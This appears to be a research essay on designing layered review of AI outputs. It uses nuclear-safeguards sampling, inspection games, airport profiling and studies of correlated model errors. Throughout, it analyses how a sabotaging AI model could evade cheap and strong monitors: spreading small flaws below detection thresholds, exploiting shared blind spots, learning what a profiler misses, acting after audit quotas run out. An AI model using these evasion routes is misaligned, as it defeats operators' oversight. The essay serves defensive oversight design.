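| 90 | 400 | 4.1% | 0.7% | 97% | 47% |
| 99 | 33 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is still the minimax allocation, because repetition raises the chance of catching A and the chance of catching B while keeping them equal. But a small move away from it is now much more worthwhile. Replacing nine human audits with 367 strong checks lowers the chance of catching B by three percentage points and raises the chance of catching A by 47.

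If the two methods are equally likely, the split in the fourth row catches the attacker 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for the splits in the first and last rows. With a single act, human audits were worth buying only if B was about 98% likely. With 88 acts, a few hundred strong checks will almost certainly catch A, so more of them add very little and the money is better spent on audits.

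The minimax allocation changes if one method takes more acts than the other. If A takes 10 acts and B takes 100, the minimax allocation is about 83 audits and 680 strong checks, which catches either method about 49% of the time.

These figures assume that each act has an independent chance of detection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, distinguishes in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) between random error, which averages out over repeated measurements, and systematic error, which does not. A monitor's blind spot is a systematic error. Suppose the strong monitor's 90% recall means that it always recognises nine attackers in ten and never recognises the tenth. If it reads 40% of outputs, it has an 89% chance of catching an attacker who commits ten acts, and no number of acts can raise this above 90%. If its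 misses were independent, the chance over ten acts would be 99%.

A catch may also come late. If each act has a 36% chance of being caught, an average of 1.8 acts succeed before the first catch. At 0.8%, the average is about 125, so an attacker that acted once a day would go uncaught for about four months on average.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

IAEA inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount needed for one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, and for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel it is enough to contain 75 kg of uranium-235. Anyone who takes that much usually has to take it from several items, and inspectors need to find only one of those items.

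Suppose a store holds *N* items, a thief has emptied *D* of them, and inspectors check *n* at random. Each emptied item has a chance 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample. If these chances were independent, the inspectors would miss every emptied item with probability (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ. Setting this equal to β, the highest acceptable chance of missing the theft, gives

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)).

This is the formula for repeated acts, with *n*/*N* as the chance of detection and *D* as the number of acts. It slightly overstates the number of checks needed, because inspectors never check the same item twice.

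In *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Geist (2017) works through a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A thief would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies to obtain 75 kg. For a 50% chance of detection,

*n* = 100 × (1 − 0.5^(1/15)) = 4.5,

so the inspectors check five. The exact chance of a catch with five checks is 56%. A 90% chance would take 15 checks.

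The same formula gives the number of random human audits needed in the invented example, if auditors recognise every bad output they read:

| Bad outputs among 10,000 | Audits for a 50% chance | Cost | Audits for a 90% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | $200,000 | 9,000 | $360,000 |
| 10 | 670 | $26,800 | 2,057 | $82,280 |
| 100 | 70 | $2,800 | 228 | $9,120 |
| 1,000 | 7 | $280 | 23 | $920 |

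Human audits alone have little chance of catching a lone bad output, but they become affordable at around 100 bad outputs a day. At that rate, even if auditors recognised only 70% of bad outputs, 99 audits would give an even chance of catching at least one.

### Three instruments for three kinds of theft

A thief can also take a little material from many items and leave each one looking almost normal. The IAEA's glossary describes three levels of "defect". In a gross defect, all or most of an item's material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

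Geist matches each level with a type of measurement. A crude instrument shows whether an item contains nuclear material at all. A quantitative instrument shows whether the amount agrees with the plant's records to within about 10%. For the smallest thefts, a laboratory analyses a sample and can detect a difference of about 1%.

In Geist's example, a stock of 200 items holds 5 kg each, and inspectors want a 50% chance of detecting the loss of 75 kg. The formula gives ten measurements in total. The IAEA's software divides them into six crude, three quantitative and one precise. If each instrument always notices a theft that is large enough for it, the plan works out roughly as follows:

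| Theft | Items altered | Measurements able to notice | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from each item | 15 | 10 | 55% |
| Half of each item | 30 | 4 | 48% |
| 7.5% of each item | 200 | 1 | nearly 100% |

A thief who takes the least from each item has to alter every item, so one precise measurement is enough to detect the theft. The expensive instrument can therefore be used for the smallest share of the checks.

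The plan is weakest against thefts just too small for an instrument to detect. If the crude instrument detects only empty items, a thief can take 80% of the material from 19 items, and the chance of detection falls to 33%. According to the glossary, a plan may miss its target for this reason, since detection depends on recognising a defect as well as selecting the right item.

Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) plan for such a thief in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*. Their example is a pond with 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each containing 2 kg of plutonium in 96 thin rods called pins. A thief needs 384 pins to obtain 8 kg. The crude instrument takes three seconds per assembly and detects only a completely empty one. A better camera takes a minute and detects when at least 30% of the pins are missing. A scanner takes seven minutes, including time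 to position the assembly, and detects a single missing pin.

Between two thresholds, a thief should take as many pins as possible from each assembly, because this leaves fewer altered assemblies to find. Inspectors therefore have to plan for only three thefts:

| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies altered | Instruments able to notice | Measurements for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 | Scanner | 379 |
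| 95 | 5 | Scanner and camera | 922 |
| 96 | 4 | All three | 1,094 |

The best plan uses the scanner 379 times, the camera 543 times and the crude instrument 172 times. It would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. The scanner accounts for 83% of that time. A plan with a 50% chance of detection takes about 17 hours.

The scanner gets a much larger share of the work here than the precise measurement does in Geist's example, because the camera misses the loss of up to 28 pins from an assembly, so the thief has to alter only 14 assemblies. If the camera could detect a 10% loss, the thief could take at most nine pins from each assembly and would have to alter 43. The same formula would then give about 131 scanner measurements instead of 379.

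Krieger and colleagues also calculate that, without the camera, a 90% chance of detection in a pond of 2,000 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium each takes 1,072 scanner measurements and 296 crude ones. With the camera in place of the crude instrument, it takes 560 scanner measurements and 808 camera measurements. The total is the same, but the inspection time falls from about 125 hours to 79.

Using the crude instrument on everything cannot make up for too few precise checks. In the same pond, 20 scanner measurements and a crude check of the other 1,980 assemblies give only about a 3% chance of detection, because the thief can leave one pin in each of three assemblies and the crude instrument will not detect the theft. Operators who run a cheap monitor on every output and audit very few have the same problem if the attacker knows how bad an output can be before the monitor flags it.

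### How well the assumptions hold

Most sampling plans assume that a thief takes the same amount from every altered item. In *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling*, Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021) test an uneven theft from a pond of 2,000 assemblies, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. The thief takes 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of 10 others. A plan with a 50% detection target uses the scanner 97 times, the camera 162 times and the crude instrument 59 times. It detects this theft 91% of the time.

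That thief alters 31 assemblies, which makes the inspectors' job easy. An uneven theft that works better for the thief takes 95 pins from each of four assemblies and the last four pins from a fifth. The camera can detect the changes to the first four but not the fifth, and the same plan detects the theft only about 45% of the time. Krieger and colleagues left open whether equal theft is the worst case. This example shows that it is not quite, although detection falls by only five percentage points.

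Joyce and colleagues, who now included Krieger, also corrected an error in the earlier paper. Krieger and colleagues had calculated that the chance of detection fell from 91% to 85% if inspectors chose the camera's sample before the scanner's. The simulation gave 91% in either order, and Joyce and colleagues proved that the order never matters for thefts of this kind. The earlier calculation had left out the heavily altered assemblies that the scanner could still find after the camera missed them. Operators can also check their own algebra with little effort by simulating their review policy.

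Inspectors also group similar items and usually plan for each group separately. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations For IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) explain that inspectors usually judge a plan by its lowest chance of detecting a theft, whether the thief empties a few items or takes a little from many. But a thief can also split the theft between groups. In one of their examples, two groups each have a plan with a 90% target. A thief who takes 2 kg from one group and 6 kg from the other faces an 88% chance of detection. Adding three scanner measurements, three camera measurements and one crude measurement to each group restores the 90%, at least for splits in whole kilograms. Operators with separate review plans for code and customer replies should likewise test those plans against attacks that use both.

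The sharp thresholds are a simplification. Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation*, removed plates one at a time from research reactor fuel and measured the fuel after each removal. The results fit a smooth S-shaped curve, with larger losses steadily easier to notice. Their simulations also suggested "significant complexity" in how well inspectors detect partial defects when the thief takes unequal amounts. This is a reason to measure each monitor's recall at several levels of severity, because a single average does not show the level at which an attacker would choose to operate.

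### When small harms look like honest mistakes

The three instruments correspond roughly to the cheap monitor, the strong monitor and the human audit. A few obviously terrible outputs are like emptied items, and the cheap monitor can check every output for them. Moderate sabotage needs the strong monitor. If an attacker makes every output slightly worse, a human auditor may review one of those outputs even if there are very few audits.

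Unlike nuclear instruments, each of which detects everything a cruder one would, reviewers of AI outputs have strengths that overlap only partly, as with methods A and B. Operators therefore cannot assume that a human audit replaces a strong check.

Recognizing sabotage is a bigger problem. An inspector can compare a fuel assembly with a record of what it should contain, so a missing pin is obvious. Code has no such record, so an auditor who finds a small flaw may be unable to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake, even after hours of work.

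Safeguards researchers have a partial answer for losses too small to see in single items. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests...* adds a test of the combined difference between the plant's records and the inspectors' measurements. Suppose each measurement has a random error of 1% and the thief has taken 0.5% of every item. No single result looks unusual, but averaging over 36 items reduces the random error to about 0.17%, a third of the loss.

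Operators can do something similar by counting flaws. Suppose 2% of a model's code changes contain a small flaw when the model works honestly, and sabotage adds flaws to another 1%. The operators must then detect a rise from 2% to 3%. If auditors make no mistakes and the operators accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 1,400 audits, which cost $56,000, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If each act of sabotage were recognisable on sight, 161 audits would give the same 80% chance of finding one.

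The strong monitor can detect this change far more cheaply. With 90% recall and a 2.5% false-positive rate, it would have to read about 3,500 outputs, which would cost $3,500. Nobody has to investigate its individual alarms, because only the total matters. Harm that shows up only in totals is therefore a reason to spend more on monitors, as long as they can detect that kind of flaw.

The saving depends on a stable monitor. If its false-positive rate rose from 2.5% to 3.4%, the total would rise as much as it would under the sabotage, and reading more outputs would not distinguish the two causes. Rescoring a fixed set of labelled outputs, as in the earlier work on drifting judges, would show whether the monitor had changed. The operators also need a baseline for honest work. If the model has produced slightly flawed code from the start, there would be no rise in its records, and the best comparison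 may be a trusted model doing the same tasks.

### Spreading a few inspections over many periods

An organisation that can afford a thorough review on only a few days has to choose which days. Melvin Dresher studied this problem for arms control in 1962, and Michael Maschler extended the analysis in 1966. In Dresher's game, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The other side sees each inspection and knows how many remain. The game is recursive because, after each period, the players face a smaller version of it.

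A small case shows how to solve it. Suppose there is one inspection, and an attacker can act once. The attacker gains 1 if nobody inspects at that moment and loses 1 if caught. With two periods left, let *p* be the chance that the inspector inspects now:

- If the attacker acts now, it gains 1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 1 with probability *p*, for an average of 1 − 2*p*.
- If it waits and the inspector inspects now, the last period is safe and the attacker gains 1. If the inspector also waits, the last period is certain to have an inspection, so the attacker does nothing. The average is *p*.

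The two averages are equal when *p* is one third, and the attacker's average gain is also one third. With three periods left, acting at once still gives 1 − 2*p*. Waiting gives 1 if the inspector uses the inspection and one third if not, for an average of *p* + (1 − *p*)/3. The averages are equal when *p* is one quarter, and the attacker's average gain is one half.

The inspector therefore inspects the first period with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. The last period gets a higher probability because an early inspection leaves the attacker free afterwards. If the attacker could not see the inspections, the inspector could choose each period with probability 1/3, and the attacker's average gain would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Operators can get this benefit by hiding from the reviewed model which of its outputs they have audited.

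Von Stengel solves the game for any number of acts, with a catch ending the game. Let *n* be the number of periods left, *m* the number of inspections left and *b* the penalty for a caught act as a multiple of its gain. The chance of an inspection in the current period is *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) ÷ *s*(*n*, *m*), where

*s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *b*^(*m* − *i*),

the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *m*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. In the small case, this gives 1 ÷ 4 for the first period, as before.

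The formula does not depend on how many acts the attacker intends, so the inspector can follow the same plan against one act or many, without knowing how many have already gone unnoticed. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty is proportional to what the attacker would have gained from the act. That condition is hard to meet for an AI model, because operators can hardly measure its possible gains.

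Suppose an organisation can review a model's work thoroughly on 5 of 20 days, and an attacker gains 1 from each undetected act and loses 1 if caught. The organisation should have about a 23% chance of reviewing the first day, slightly less than the 25% that an even spread would give. An attacker that plans only one act gains 0.54 on average, and one that acts as often as it can gains about 1.8. Repetition helps the attacker much less than one might expect, because getting caught ends the game.

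If the inspector commits to these odds, the other side follows the rules while any inspections remain and breaks them in every period after the last one. An organisation should therefore not let the model see it use up a fixed quota of reviews. It can avoid the problem by giving every output a constant chance of review, or by choosing which outputs to audit after the work is finished.

Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, study a version in which the game continues after a catch. A company has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one in the river each day for 20 days. Legal disposal costs half as much per truckload as being caught, and the inspector can watch the river on only one day. The inspector's best policy is to use the inspection on the first day with probability one half, since saving it has little value if the company can keep dumping after a catch. The company's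 expected cost is about that of one caught truckload, a tenth of what it would pay to dispose of all 20 legally.

Operators who correct a bad output and let the model continue are in much the same position as this inspector. A 50% chance of catching at least one of 88 acts is far more useful if they respond by suspending the model and reviewing its earlier work.

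## When does adding a cheap monitor help little or make review worse?

In the invented example, the cheap monitor costs $100 of the day's $4,100 budget. Using its ranking to decide what to review with the rest of the money catches 68.4% of bad outputs, compared with about 15% if the strong monitor picked outputs at random for the same money. This advantage can shrink or disappear when the monitors make the same mistakes, when an attacker learns what the cheap monitor misses, or when extra checking moves the misbehaviour elsewhere or overturns correct verdicts.

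### Different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed slightly more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A stronger monitor may therefore share more of its errors with a capable model it reviews.

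In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This matters because a trusted monitor may well be a smaller model from the same family as the one it reviews.

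More recent tests also found that models tend to make similar errors. When models got questions about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

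*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the test closest to a review cascade. It studied two cheap "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which choose among fixed answers and write no text. Three costlier language models graded the same essays, chats and other responses. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, the language models repeated its wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

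Some of these errors may be defensible. On work that several people had rated, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. None of these tests involved anyone trying to hide a flaw, so the overlap for sabotage could be larger or smaller.

### When overlap helps and when it hurts

Suppose the cheap monitor flags 80% of bad outputs and the strong monitor flags 90%. The way operators combine the flags determines how much it matters that both monitors miss some of the same bad outputs.

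In a serial arrangement, a human sees an output only if both monitors flag it, so a bad output escapes review if either one misses it. Suppose the cheap monitor misses 20% of bad outputs and the strong one misses 10%. If they never miss the same output, 30% escape. If the cheap monitor also misses everything the strong one misses, only 20% escape, so overlap in their misses helps. In a parallel arrangement, a flag from either monitor is enough, so a bad output escapes only if both miss it, and overlap hurts.

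Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share that both miss. If the monitors miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the bad outputs, and their misses have correlation ρ, that share is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' mistakes on false claims. The table includes that value and assumes that auditors recognise 95% of the bad outputs they read:

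| Overlap in misses | Both monitors miss | Serial: final recall after audit | Parallel: share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.5% | 100% |
| Independent | 2% | 68.4% | 98% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 5% | 71.3% | 95% |
| Full | 10% | 76% | 90% |

The second row shows the cascade calculated earlier. Its assumption of independent errors is cautious for missed outputs, not optimistic as previously described, because shared misses would raise the cascade's recall.

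The assumption that the two monitors err independently is optimistic for false alarms. The strong monitor flags 7.5% of harmless outputs, which would be about 750 if it read the whole day's work. If its false alarms are unrelated to the cheap monitor's, about 75 of them fall among the 1,000 outputs that the cheap monitor passes on. But both monitors may flag the same unusual, harmless work. In the worst case, all 750 are among those 1,000, and auditing them would cost $30,000 instead of $3,000. The operators would then have to raise the strong monitor's threshold and accept lower recall. They should therefore measure its false-positive rate on outputs that the cheap monitor has flagged, since a random sample of all outputs could greatly understate that rate.

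Operators could consider running the two monitors in parallel once the strong one is cheap enough to read everything, but by then the cheap monitor adds little. With a correlation of 0.25, its flags raise the share of bad outputs flagged from 90% to 95%, but they also add about 925 false alarms a day if the monitors' false alarms are independent. Auditing those false alarms would cost $37,000 a day, or nearly $800,000 for each additional bad output caught if there is one bad output a day.

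### Nine judges and two votes

Operators might hope to overcome shared errors by adding more monitors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and a majority of 100 people set the correct answer. If *k* judges have an average error correlation φ, they carry about as much information as

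*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli found that removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

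Similarly, on the Colombian law benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that a vote, cascade or any other rule that picks one of the models' answers must fail when every model is wrong. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed the same 17, or 5.2%. Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the 5.2% figure is uncertain, but the low end of its 95% confidence interval, 3%, is still above the prediction. Pairwise correlations can therefore make a large group of monitors look safer than it is.

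Rao and Callison-Burch's cascades kept the decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that fell back on the vendors' cheaper language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. But on most of the nine sets of tasks, a cascade as accurate as the best language model cost less than half as much. A cheap first monitor should likewise help operators mainly by reducing cost.

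Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a fallback that errs on different cases from the first stage. Choosing one from another company does not reliably ensure this. When Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors directly.

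Operators can do this with their planted bad outputs. If every monitor misses a bad output, no way of combining their flags will catch it, so the share of bad outputs that all the monitors miss is the lowest miss rate any combination of them can achieve. Operators can then run a candidate monitor on the same set to see whether it catches any of those outputs. Kohli also recommends calculating the effective number of votes and treating a panel's results with caution if that number is less than half the number of judges.

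Gorbett and colleagues also have a partial check that needs no labelled examples. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must have made a shared error. The check cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

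Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same tasks, about twice the figure for the nine models, which is a reason to keep paying for human auditors. The estimate is rough because it comes from simulated panels that treat people as interchangeable, and because the answer key was itself a human majority vote.

### A first filter that attackers can satisfy

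Airport profiling works like a cheap first monitor. A profiler sorts passengers by how suspicious they seem, which determines who gets the costly inspection.

Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan (2010), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security*, model a system that the TSA, the US airport security agency, once used. Staff searched everyone the profiler classified as a likely attacker and sent everyone else through a screening device. The paper compares this system with having no profiler on four measures: cost, detection of attackers, reliability of the device's alarms and inconvenience to ordinary passengers. Adding the profiler improved all four only if it was good enough relative to the device. If the device was good enough, adding the profiler could make all four worse.

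AI review has a similar problem if the cheap monitor sends the outputs it rates most suspicious straight to human auditors. In the example, that plan catches 47.5% of bad outputs, compared with 68.4% when the strong monitor checks those outputs first. Skipping the strong monitor wastes more of the auditors' time the better that monitor is.

To remedy this, Cavusoglu and colleagues propose screening both groups with devices configured separately for each group. Profiling then makes alarms more reliable, reduces inconvenience and improves overall welfare, even when the devices are good. The equivalent for AI review is the policy described earlier, in which the strong monitor's threshold varies with the cheap monitor's ranking.

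Critics of profiling object that attackers can change their behaviour to look harmless. A 2013 sequel, *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, accounts for this in both arrangements, where suspicious passengers go either to a direct search or to a differently configured device. If the TSA sets up either arrangement optimally, profiling does at least as well as no profiling on expected cost, detection of attackers and searches of ordinary passengers. The benefit grows as the profiler becomes harder to game.

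This result is more favourable to profiling than the 2010 one, probably because an optimal setup can give a poor profiler little or no influence. To do that, operators have to know how easily attackers can game the profiler. If they rely on a recall figure measured before attackers adapted, they may trust the profiler too much.

Suppose an attacker in this example can keep a share *g* of its bad outputs out of the cheap monitor's top 10%, where the cascade never checks them. The cascade's recall falls to 68.4% × (1 − *g*), while random strong checks still catch about 15%. The cascade remains better until *g* reaches about 78%, after which operators would do better to ignore the cheap monitor's ranking. Since they will rarely know *g*, a minimum rate of random checks is a sensible hedge.

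Better screening for everyone may also do more good than a better profiler. In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) tentatively conclude this from a simple model of terrorist attacks. They point out that selecting the right passenger achieves little if the search then misses the weapon.

Suppose a profiler sends 60% of attackers to a careful search that catches 90% of them, and the rest go through ordinary screening that catches 30%, so 66% are caught overall. Raising the share sent to the careful search from 60% to 80% increases the total to 78%, and so does raising the catch rate of ordinary screening from 30% to 60%. But if attackers can learn in advance how the profiler will classify them, only those it clears will attack. Improving the profiler then leaves detection at 30%, while improving ordinary screening raises it to 60%.

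Martonosi and Barnett also think the critics overlook a benefit of profiling, which is that having to probe the system to learn how it will respond can deter attackers, including some who would have succeeded. An AI model running in many copies may have less to lose from probing than a person does, so operators should not count on this deterrent. The better baseline for them would be a more accurate check that every output has some chance of receiving.

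### When more inspection leaves the inspector worse off

A new monitor can also change where misbehaviour happens. In *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013) study an inspector who divides a limited resource among several sites and a violator who chooses where to break the rules, with neither seeing the other's choice first. They find that giving the inspector more of the resource can lower the inspector's payoff, and compare this with Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

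In one example, the violator gains 30 from an uninspected violation at the first site, 25 at the second and less at the other five. Each unit of inspection at a site lowers the violator's gain there by 1. If the violation happens at that site, each unit is also worth 10 to the inspector at the first site and 20 at the second.

With up to 5 units, the inspector puts them all on the first site. The violator still prefers that site, because the gain there is at least 30 − 5 = 25. At 5 units, inspection is worth 5 × 10 = 50 to the inspector. With slightly more, the violator starts to use the second site a third of the time. Each unit is then worth an average of 6.7 wherever the inspector puts it, and the total drops to about 33. It returns to 50 only at 7.5 units, so Deutsch and colleagues conclude that an inspector offered between 5 and 7.5 units would prefer to stay at 5.

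These payoffs leave out the damage from the violation itself. Deutsch and colleagues can omit it when solving the game because it doesn't affect either side's equilibrium choices, but it does affect whether the inspector is worse off overall. Just above 5 units, the inspector loses about 17 in inspection value, and a third of the violations move to the second site. If a violation there does at least 50 less damage than one at the first site, the extra resource leaves the inspector no worse off.

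Under the model, an inspector should refuse a small increase in units or hold out for a large one. With 122 units, the inspector can remove the gain from violating at every site. An inspector who can commit to a split in advance cannot do worse with more units, because the split can leave the extra ones unused.

A monitor that reads only code changes might lead an attacker to use customer replies instead. Before buying it, operators should estimate the expected loss from each kind of attack with and without the monitor, including attacks it doesn't cover. If the attacker would switch to a more harmful attack, operators could split the money between code changes and customer replies.

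### When the costlier model makes the decision worse

Reviewers often use a cheap monitor to choose which outputs get a more expensive review. This helps only if the second review improves the final decision. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) tested whether it does in software for self-driving cars. The first check ran an object detector on low-resolution camera images, and the second ran the same detector at a higher resolution. The study measured whether switching to the higher resolution led to better braking or steering.

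Most switches from the cheap version to the costly one changed nothing. When a switch did make a difference, the costly version made the decision worse in 34% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset and driving system. In one scene, the costly version detected a bus that the cheap version had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the braking system miscalculated its position and braked hard.

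On 850 recorded scenes, using the costly version for every image reduced the measure of bad braking by only 1.1%, with a confidence interval from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction. Switching to it for at most a fifth of the images, chosen with hindsight as the most useful, reduced the measure by 31%, but no real system has that hindsight. A trained selector reduced it by about 13% on separate test scenes, with a wide interval from 2% to 30%.

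In driving, the costly detector's result replaces the cheap one's and a fixed rule acts on it, whereas an auditor can consider both monitors' results. But if the strong monitor is allowed to clear outputs that the cheap one flagged, it may clear one that was flagged correctly.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that on essays by language learners, the Decider matched the human rating 47.1% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 29.8%, although Gemini cost 357 times as much across all the tasks. Gemini was right on 9.4% of the essays that the Decider got wrong, and wrong on 47.2% of those that the Decider got right. Passing every essay to Gemini would have corrected about 5% of all verdicts and turned about 22% from right to wrong. Nearly half of the human labels depended on how the researchers rounded an average, so the exact figures are uncertain.

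Cong and Luong propose using the extra computation where it is likely to improve the decision. On the test scenes, a selector trained on this goal removed 12 to 16 percentage points more of the braking loss than the same selector trained on measures of detection quality. For review, operators can run both monitors on planted bad outputs and harmless ones, and record where the strong monitor corrects the other's verdict and where it replaces a right verdict with a wrong one. They can then escalate the types of output where the corrections outweigh the new errors, counting a missed bad output more heavily than a false alarm.

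They should also count the cost of running the selector. Some of Cong and Luong's selectors used 18% to 19% as much computation as the compute-intensive detector just to prepare their inputs, and lost their advantage once that computation was included. If the cheap monitor in the example cost 18 cents per output instead of one cent, reading the day's work would cost $1,800. The remaining $2,300 would pay for about 575 strong checks and 43 audits, and the system would catch about 61% of bad outputs instead of 68%.
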